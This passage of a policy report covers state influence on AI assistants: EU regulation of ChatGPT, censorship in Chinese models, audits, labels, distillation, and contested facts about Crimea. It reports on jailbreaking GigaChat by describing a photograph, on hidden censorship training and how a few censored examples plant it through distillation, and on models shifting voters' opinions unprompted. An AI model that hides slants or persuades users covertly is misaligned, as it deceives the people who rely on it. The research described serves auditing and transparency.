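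Even a complete list of domains would miss much of the Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found, because most of it had spread beyond known government and news sites. A training summary also doesn't reveal the system prompt, the output filter or the pages an assistant retrieves.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the Digital Services Act's strictest category for search. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks by January 2027, including those to elections, fundamental rights and public security. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers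 access to data.

The DSA lists harm to media pluralism as one of the risks to be assessed. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) therefore argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study such risks. With that data, they could measure how often ChatGPT cites state-controlled outlets in each language, which the study of news traffic and citations could do only from a small sample.

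Other researchers have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This right is less useful than it would be on a social network, because most of ChatGPT's answers are private.

The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the designation should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The Commission had not published the full decision when they wrote, and its scope will depend on how the Commission supervises OpenAI.

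The search engine category fits ChatGPT badly. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points out that the DSA presumes search engines to be neutral toward content that others produce, and so to have no editorial responsibility. ChatGPT, however, writes its own answers. The DSA thus regulates ChatGPT as a service without editorial responsibility, while the Media Freedom Act covers only companies that have it. Classifying ChatGPT as an online platform would have created another problem. Platforms are largely exempt from liability for what their users post, and OpenAI could have argued that this exemption covered ChatGPT's answers.

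The classification affects advertising, which OpenAI is introducing in ChatGPT across Europe. The Media Freedom Act defines state advertising as messages in media services or online platforms, so its reporting rules may not cover what a ministry spends on advertising in a search engine. The advertisements should still appear in the public archive that the DSA requires.

The Commission designated the first services in April 2023, and they published their audit reports in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first audit report would appear in spring 2028.

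### Sanctioned outlets in answers

Since March 2022, EU sanctions have prohibited companies from broadcasting RT and Sputnik or helping to distribute their content. That month, the Commission told Google that links to the two outlets, and excerpts from them, should not appear in search results in the EU. Assistants have since cited sanctioned outlets, and Maristany de las Casas asks the Commission to clarify how the sanctions apply to assistants. Now that the Commission regards ChatGPT as a search engine, treating a link there differently from a link on Google would be hard to justify, but a paraphrase without a link is a more difficult case.

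Users can't see when a company has removed a source to comply with the sanctions. If the company deletes the link but the model still relies on a reposted copy or on its training data, users lose the only sign of where the claim came from. Maristany de las Casas suggests that companies either block these sources or label them with their origin and ownership. Labelling gives users more information, but it keeps the link in place, which the sanctions may forbid. The sanctions don't cover most other governments' media, so an assistant can cite Xinhua freely.

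### Six disclosures for two assistants

Disclosing only who owns an assistant would reveal little about it, because it can pick up a political line from text or instructions that the owner never wrote. A fuller disclosure would have six items, which the table applies to DeepSeek and ChatGPT.

| Item | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and funder | Private Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | Private American company; the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft hold large stakes |
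| Legal duties on content | Public in Chinese law, but users have to find them there | Vary by country; for the UAE, OpenAI planned to notify users when the law restricted an answer |
| System prompt | Published for some 2025 versions | Not published in full |
| Refusal policy | No public list of political subjects | General rules in a public document, the Model Spec |
| Source mix by language | Not published | Not published |
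| Audit results | Tests by outsiders | Tests by outsiders and OpenAI's own; a DSA audit will follow |

DeepSeek's published prompts contained little more than the assistant's name, its maker and the date. Even if complete, they could reveal nothing about censorship, because developers can put political limits into the training or the output filter. The company's legal duties are more informative. In the passage on data in its V4 model card, DeepSeek promises to comply with laws on intellectual property, trade secrets and privacy, but doesn't mention "core socialist values". A foreign user would learn more from one sentence in the app about China's content rules than from the prompt.

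Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the centre's transparency index, scored DeepSeek 0 on disclosure of how it acquires data. DeepSeek had stated that it used public web pages, e-books and licensed data, which evidently was not specific enough. But DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models' parameters, so researchers can test the models without the company's filter, which they can't do with the models behind ChatGPT.

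OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names an Irish subsidiary as the provider. Regulators need to know which company is answerable, but that entry does not mention the Emirati investment in OpenAI. The Model Spec explains how OpenAI wants its models to handle contested subjects, but its rules are too general for a reader to have predicted how often GPT-5.2 refused the Oversight Board's requests for criticism.

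The most serious gap in both companies' disclosures is the mix of sources. Without releasing the documents, each company could publish the share of its Chinese, Russian or Turkmen training text that comes from state-controlled outlets, and the share of its citations that go to those outlets.

Some governments already receive more information about assistants than users do. Chinese companies must file with their regulator before launch, and American agencies can ask vendors whether they changed a model to comply with another country's rules. Neither government has to publish what it learns.

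### Evidence on state-media labels

YouTube began labelling state-funded broadcasters in 2018, and Facebook and Twitter followed in 2020. For a 2020 article in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross tested such labels on RT videos containing election misinformation. The labels reduced the videos' influence, but only if they were prominent enough for viewers to notice.

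Fan Liang, Qinfeng Zhu and Gabriel Miao Li studied 49,126 tweets from 30 Chinese media accounts before and after Twitter labelled the accounts. In the *International Journal of Press/Politics* (2022), they report that sharing fell immediately and stayed lower, especially for political content. However, Twitter stopped recommending the accounts at the same time, so the label may explain only part of the drop. When Twitter dropped the labels in April 2023, NewsGuard counted a 70% rise in engagement with English-language accounts of Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media over the next 90 days. Twitter was also changing how widely it showed these accounts, so the removal of the labels may explain only part of that rise.

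Labels on AI text have been less effective. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, which were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly all participants believed the labels. A "Written by AI" label doesn't identify whose interests a text serves, so a label that names a controlling government might have more effect. To work on an assistant, it would have to appear next to the answer or citation, where users would see it.

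### How far a slanted assistant moves opinion

A model can shift opinions without being told to persuade. Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the 2024 presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. All three models leaned toward Joe Biden. After five exchanges, Biden's lead over Donald Trump among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

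In other experiments, researchers told the model which side to take. In *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues reported that a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. A model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, the effect on voters who supported the other side was about 10 points.

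Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues (*Science*, 2025). Post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%, more than personalising the arguments or using a larger model did. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to reduce accuracy. In the most persuasive setup, opinions moved by about 16 points. Roughly 40% of the effect remained a month later.

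These figures probably overstate the effect of one ordinary answer from a nationally aligned assistant, because participants held whole conversations about a political question and the strongest effects came from models meant to persuade. But someone may consult an assistant every day for years. People also tend to know less about a distant border dispute than about their own country's candidates, so they may resist a slanted account of the dispute less. Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested models with a liberal or conservative slant on 299 Americans, using unfamiliar topics. Participants moved toward the model's side even when it opposed their own party, although those who knew more about AI seemed to move somewhat less.

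### Labels and audits as political instruments

In April 2023, Twitter labelled the American broadcaster NPR "US state-affiliated media", the category it used for RT and Xinhua. NPR said that its editors were independent and that less than 1% of its budget came directly from the federal government. Twitter changed the wording to "government-funded", NPR stopped posting, and Twitter then removed such labels from all outlets, including RT and Xinhua. Published criteria like State Media Monitor's make this kind of misuse easier to challenge, but they can't prevent disputes. Labels also have to change when a government takes over an outlet, as happened with Voice of America in 2025.

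A more serious problem is that a government that audits assistants for bias can punish answers it dislikes while claiming to defend neutrality. Critics of the American neutrality order made this objection, and it also applies to Europe. The Commission can fine OpenAI up to 6% of its global revenue, and "civic discourse", one of the DSA's risk categories, is broad enough to cover almost any political answer. The DSA leaves the audit to an outside firm, which separates the auditor from the government, but OpenAI chooses and pays that firm.

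Ball and Hackemann extend the concern to alignment research itself. They argue that methods for making a model follow human intentions work equally well regardless of whose intentions they are. A method that helps a filter recognise bomb-making instructions more precisely can do the same for criticism of a president. They cite *Financial Times* journalists who watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann also expect strict rules to spread, since it may be cheaper for a company to apply the most restrictive country's limits to everyone than to train separate versions.

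Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that governments have simpler tools, such as banning foreign models, as China does. Governments do have such tools, but a ban only removes an assistant, whereas post-training can produce one that argues the government's case. They also discuss a libertarian view that jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, are a kind of insurance for people under censorship. Meduza got an answer about Tiananmen from GigaChat by describing a photograph, though most users won't know which questions to disguise. Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, since the same methods keep models from helping criminals or encouraging suicide, but they ask for outside scrutiny and a choice of competing models.

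Audits are open to the same misuse. Under Russia's draft rules, a state institute compares a model's answers with reference material, and Aleph Alpha and the Estonian institute use roughly the same method. The audits differ in who writes the reference answers and what happens to a company that fails. The Russian check determines access to state contracts, whereas a low score in the Estonian ranking only damages a company's reputation.

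### Independent and repeated audits

Outside auditors can test an assistant without permission from the company or government behind it. This matters most for assistants like Alice, because European regulators would struggle to compel its maker to cooperate. An audit can also detect a slant that nobody at the company intended. Ball and Hackemann call for standard tests of suppressed information and political bias that cover many countries, since existing tests typically have a narrow focus, such as Chinese censorship, one country's politics or the divide between left and right.

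A single audit goes out of date quickly. xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025, and Alice's answer about who started the war seems to have changed from a refusal to the official account within a year. Auditors would have to repeat the same questions on a schedule, in several languages, through both the public app and the developers' interface. They would also have to keep some questions secret, because companies can train on published ones. Outsiders can't check secret questions, so auditors could publish each set after retiring it.

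Auditors also make mistakes. A preliminary certificate for DeepSeek V4 Flash from EuroSafeAI, a project at the University of Toronto, shows a grade of D beside a score of "undefined", which suggests that a missing result was given the lowest grade. Anyone can spot the mismatch because the scores are public.

An auditor's independence also depends on who funds it. Aleph Alpha competes with the companies it tested, the Estonian government funds its institute, and the EU funded Policy Genome's audit. Maristany de las Casas wants the Commission to pay for more monitoring, which would help researchers but make them depend on the regulator. Auditors with different funders could each publish their questions and the assistants' full answers. If a Brazilian university, an Indian newspaper and a European institute all found that an assistant avoided discussing the same massacre, its maker would find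 it much harder to blame the result on one auditor's politics.

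## Using and connecting models made under different national rules

Many AI products, including assistants, now run on models that other companies made in other countries. Interoperability, the ability of separate systems to work together, has three meanings here. A company can build a product on a foreign model, a developer can replace one model with another, and systems with different national positions can exchange information. In each case, the political content of an answer can change without the user knowing.

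### Chinese models in foreign products

The leading American developers keep their best models on their own servers, while most Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Developers also based 70% of the new altered versions they published in February 2026 on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023.

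Download counts are a rough measure of use. Automated systems may download the same small model repeatedly, while a large company may download a model once and serve millions of customers. Six small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 accounted for 32.9 million downloads in February 2026. But Qwen's lead is probably too large for these distortions to explain fully. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, cites Hugging Face figures of about 2.045 billion downloads for Qwen in 2026, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

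OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, measures use more directly. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of its nine busiest models were Chinese. They processed 111 trillion tokens, about 53% of the total, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. But OpenRouter's figures exclude requests that go straight to a model's developer or a cloud company, and its customers probably care more about price than most.

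Some of the products built on Chinese models are American. *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was switching to Chinese models to cut costs. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), an article in China's state-controlled Global Times, reports that the legal AI company Harvey built its first in-house model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found in August that open-weight models of any nationality were still far from the norm at large companies, though several executives were trying them out.

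Customers may not know which model they are using. The American company Cursor released its programming model Composer 2 without saying that it was built from Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat reports that a user found the Kimi name in the software's network traffic, and that a Cursor co-founder then called the omission a mistake.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with severe security flaws up to 50% more often when the prompt mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. This suggests that political training can affect a model's work on nonpolitical tasks such as programming, although the finding covers only one model, from early 2025.

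### Downloaded and hosted versions

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how filters on DeepSeek's servers can interrupt or overwrite an answer in the company's official app. Alibaba seems to use something similar for Qwen3 Max. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that some sensitive questions about Taiwan, sent to that model through a cloud service, returned error messages. A downloaded copy of a model runs without such filters but keeps whatever the developer trained into its parameters.

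In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) put 30 questions to DeepSeek-R1 on each of 96 subjects, most of them drawn from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. R1 censored all 30 answers on 66 of the subjects. It usually skipped its visible reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. Refusals made up only 2.7% of the censored answers in the researchers' larger collection.

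*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found signs of similar training in Qwen2.5. The researchers trained the base model, the version before post-training, to imitate the finished version's internal activity on harmless text. The two models then behaved alike on most subjects but still differed sharply on China-sensitive ones. A Llama 2 pair showed no such difference, so the researchers attribute it to Qwen's post-training. Anyone who downloads the finished model also gets the effects of that training.

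Another test points to the opposite conclusion. Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2026), in *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked eight models and services 100 questions on China-sensitive topics and measured how much each one's answers differed from the others'. R1 stood out when DeepSeek hosted it but not when Amazon did. That would suggest that most of the censorship comes from DeepSeek's service rather than the model itself.

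The two results may be less contradictory than they look, because Naseh and colleagues counted censored answers while Arbabi and Kerschbaum looked for an unusual overall pattern. One of Arbabi and Kerschbaum's two measures is a median, which can stay at zero even if nearly half of a model's answers are slanted. The two studies also used different questions, and a host can run the same parameters with different settings. Asking both services the 2,880 questions from the first test would settle much of the disagreement.

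Test results also depend on the language a buyer uses. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found that answers from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. A company that tested the model only in English would miss most of the Party talking points its Chinese-speaking customers see. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary used its earlier tests of DeepSeek to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous", so its choice of questions deserves as much scrutiny as a competitor's.

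The Chinese results may not hold for other countries' models, since Sber's downloadable GigaChat 3 refused few questions.

### Retrained and distilled versions

Developers can alter open-weight models, so they can try to remove a political line from them. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in 2025 and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reports in its model description, *R1 1776*, that the new version matched the original in mathematics and reasoning.

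Naseh and colleagues ran an outside check with 10,030 prompts they had selected because R1 censored them. R1's censorship rate is therefore 100%, but the comparison with other models is still useful.

| Model | Censored answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% (by selection) |
| DeepSeek-V3, the general model behind R1 | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models distilled from R1 | 0.15% to 0.30% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

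R1 1776 answered everything, but not always correctly. The researchers also got the original R1 to answer the censored questions and asked two OpenAI models which answers were more accurate. They rated the original's answers more accurate in 58% and 62.5% of comparisons. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests. The researchers were comparing Perplexity's model with a technique of their own, so someone else should repeat the test. A company that buys a "decensored" model needs to check whether its answers are accurate, as well as whether it answers.

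The low figures for the distilled models are more surprising. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually to get a smaller and cheaper version. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar result from the American company CTGT. DeepSeek V4 Flash's answer was that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. The answer from CTGT's model, distilled from it, was that the evidence showed that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT used only one pair of models and 152 pairs of prompts, and it sells distilled models, though not ones based on Chinese models.

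Distillation sometimes carries over the original model's censorship. When Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, the resulting model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Aleph Alpha suspects that Nvidia's Nemotron is another case. The most likely explanation for the mixed results is the content of the training answers. Answers about mathematics or finance contain little censorship for a model to copy, whereas a few dozen censored answers about Taiwan can be enough to teach it to censor.

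*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that products can inherit censorship from open-weight models without their users knowing. Distillation makes the source of an answer even harder to trace. The Trump administration has accused Moonshot of secretly using Anthropic's Claude Fable to build Kimi K3, and American companies are now building on K3. If the accusation is true, Harvey's legal model is based on a Chinese model that was itself built using an American one.

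### Replacing one model with another

Services like OpenRouter give many models the same interface, so a developer can often switch models by changing a single setting. Developers usually switch because of price, but governments can also force them to, as when the Trump administration's export controls took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for more than two weeks in June 2026.

Replacing one model with another can change a product's political answers even if nobody intended it. Claude and Mistral, for example, disagreed about who is responsible for the continuation of the war in Ukraine when Russia Matters asked them. A travel company that replaced Claude with Mistral to save money would give its customers a different account of the war. Its engineers would probably test speed, cost and accuracy on bookings, and might never test answers about Ukraine.

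A downloaded model is harder to replace for anyone outside the company that runs it, because neither the original developer nor a government can recall the copies. A censor in Beijing therefore can't tighten the rules on a copy in Berlin, but the developer can't correct false answers in that copy either.

### An invented report from Crimea

In this invented example, three companies, one Russian, one Ukrainian and one American, run AI systems that exchange news reports automatically. A reporter files two sentences: "A fire damaged a warehouse in Simferopol on 3 June 2026. It injured two people." Simferopol is in Crimea. Each system adds background in four fields.

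| Field | Russian system | Ukrainian system | American system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | Russia | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Russian–Ukrainian border | North of Crimea | Kerch Strait, east of Crimea | Kerch Strait, with the front line shown separately |
| Legal status of Crimea | Part of Russia since 2014 | Temporarily occupied territory of Ukraine | Ukrainian territory under Russian occupation |
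| Date the war began | 24 February 2022 (as a "special military operation") | 20 February 2014 | 24 February 2022 |

The report passes from the Russian system to the Ukrainian one and then to the American one. The Ukrainian system overwrites all four fields. The American system keeps the country name but changes the date and adds the front line. Its customer receives a record with no sign that the other two systems described the same place differently. If the report passed through the systems in the opposite order, a customer in Moscow would read that the fire happened in Russia.

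The time, the city and the number of injured people never change, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the report itself. Errors appear when other software uses the background fields. A program calculating the length of the war gets four years from one date and twelve from the other. If the American system also received the Russian version directly, it might count two fires, one in each country. An insurer that applies sanctions by country name might refuse a claim under one version and pay it under the other.

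### Country codes and map borders

Databases had this problem long before language models. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each country a short code that software can exchange, such as UA for Ukraine, and lists Crimea among Ukraine's regions. It gives Taiwan the code TW but lists it as "Taiwan, Province of China", because ISO takes its country names from the United Nations. Taiwan's government sued ISO in Switzerland over the name. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2010, holding that the dispute was political and not a matter for civil law.

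The country code works better than the name because two airlines can exchange TW without agreeing on what Taiwan is, and each can show its own passengers a different name. However, a customer who finds "Province of China" in an address form can't tell that it came from a UN list and that the shop may never have thought about it. Kosovo has no official code, so many organisations use XK, which ISO leaves free for users to assign. Software that accepts only official codes leaves Kosovo out.

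Online maps instead draw the border according to where the viewer is. In 2014, Google showed Crimea behind a solid international border on its Russian site, as part of Ukraine on its Ukrainian site, and behind a dashed line elsewhere. In 2019, Apple began to show Crimea as Russian to users in Russia. Viewers can tell from a dashed line that the border is disputed, but not from a solid one, which also gives no sign that people in the next country see a different map.

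In 2016, Gary Soeller, Karrie Karahalios and colleagues presented MapWatch, a system that continuously collected maps from Google and Bing and used paid workers to spot borders that differed between countries. It detected one change while Google was still introducing it. Auditing assistants is harder, because a map shows everyone in a country the same border, while an assistant's version can change with the language, the wording of the question or the underlying model. Often no one at the company has chosen that version.

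### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to store each contested fact with the name of whoever claims it. The Crimea record would have one field for control ("Russia, since 2014") and another for sovereignty, listing Ukraine's claim, its support in the UN General Assembly, and Russia's rival claim. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, can already hold several values for one fact and record who disputes each. For exchanges between language models, the idea still appears to be only a proposal. Researchers could test it by passing such records through several models and checking whether the claimants' names remain.

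Some software also needs a single answer. A customs program can't charge duty on two countries' terms at once, so someone has to choose a default, which is all most users will see. Listing each side's claim is wrong for events that evidence can settle. A record that listed the Bucha massacre as "claimed by Ukraine, denied by Russia" would attribute both positions correctly but mislead the reader about what happened.

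Li and colleagues found that pooling sources made answers about disputed territories more consistent but less factual. A pool that also included independent journalism might do better.

Shared audit formats exist only in part. Arbabi and Kerschbaum's method lets auditors compare models without agreeing on the correct answers, which could help institutes in countries that disagree about Taiwan. But it measures only how much a model differs from the others in its group, so a model that described the Tiananmen massacre accurately could stand out in a group of mostly Chinese models. A common format for reporting results would be less ambitious and perhaps more useful. It would record the model version, host, language, date, question and full answer. Auditors badly need something like it. Even CAISI's scores for Kimi are not directly comparable with those in its DeepSeek report, because CAISI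 added questions after the DeepSeek report.

The last remedy relies on users. If they could move easily between assistants with different outlooks, the market might provide external pluralism, as a newsstand with rival papers does. Developers already switch readily. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months. Chan and O'Brien's interviewees gave price, speed and adequate quality as their reasons, and none mentioned political answers. This is good evidence that switching is possible, but no study appears to have tested whether switching gives people a wider range of views.

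Newspaper readers could also see from the front pages that the papers disagreed. Someone who uses one assistant sees only one answer, and has to suspect a slant before looking for another. People who switch may settle on the assistant that agrees with them, as many readers of party newspapers did. They may also have fewer choices than they think, because products with different names can share a model. Qwen was the basis of 69% of the new altered versions in February 2026, so a user who compares three assistants could be comparing three products based on Qwen.
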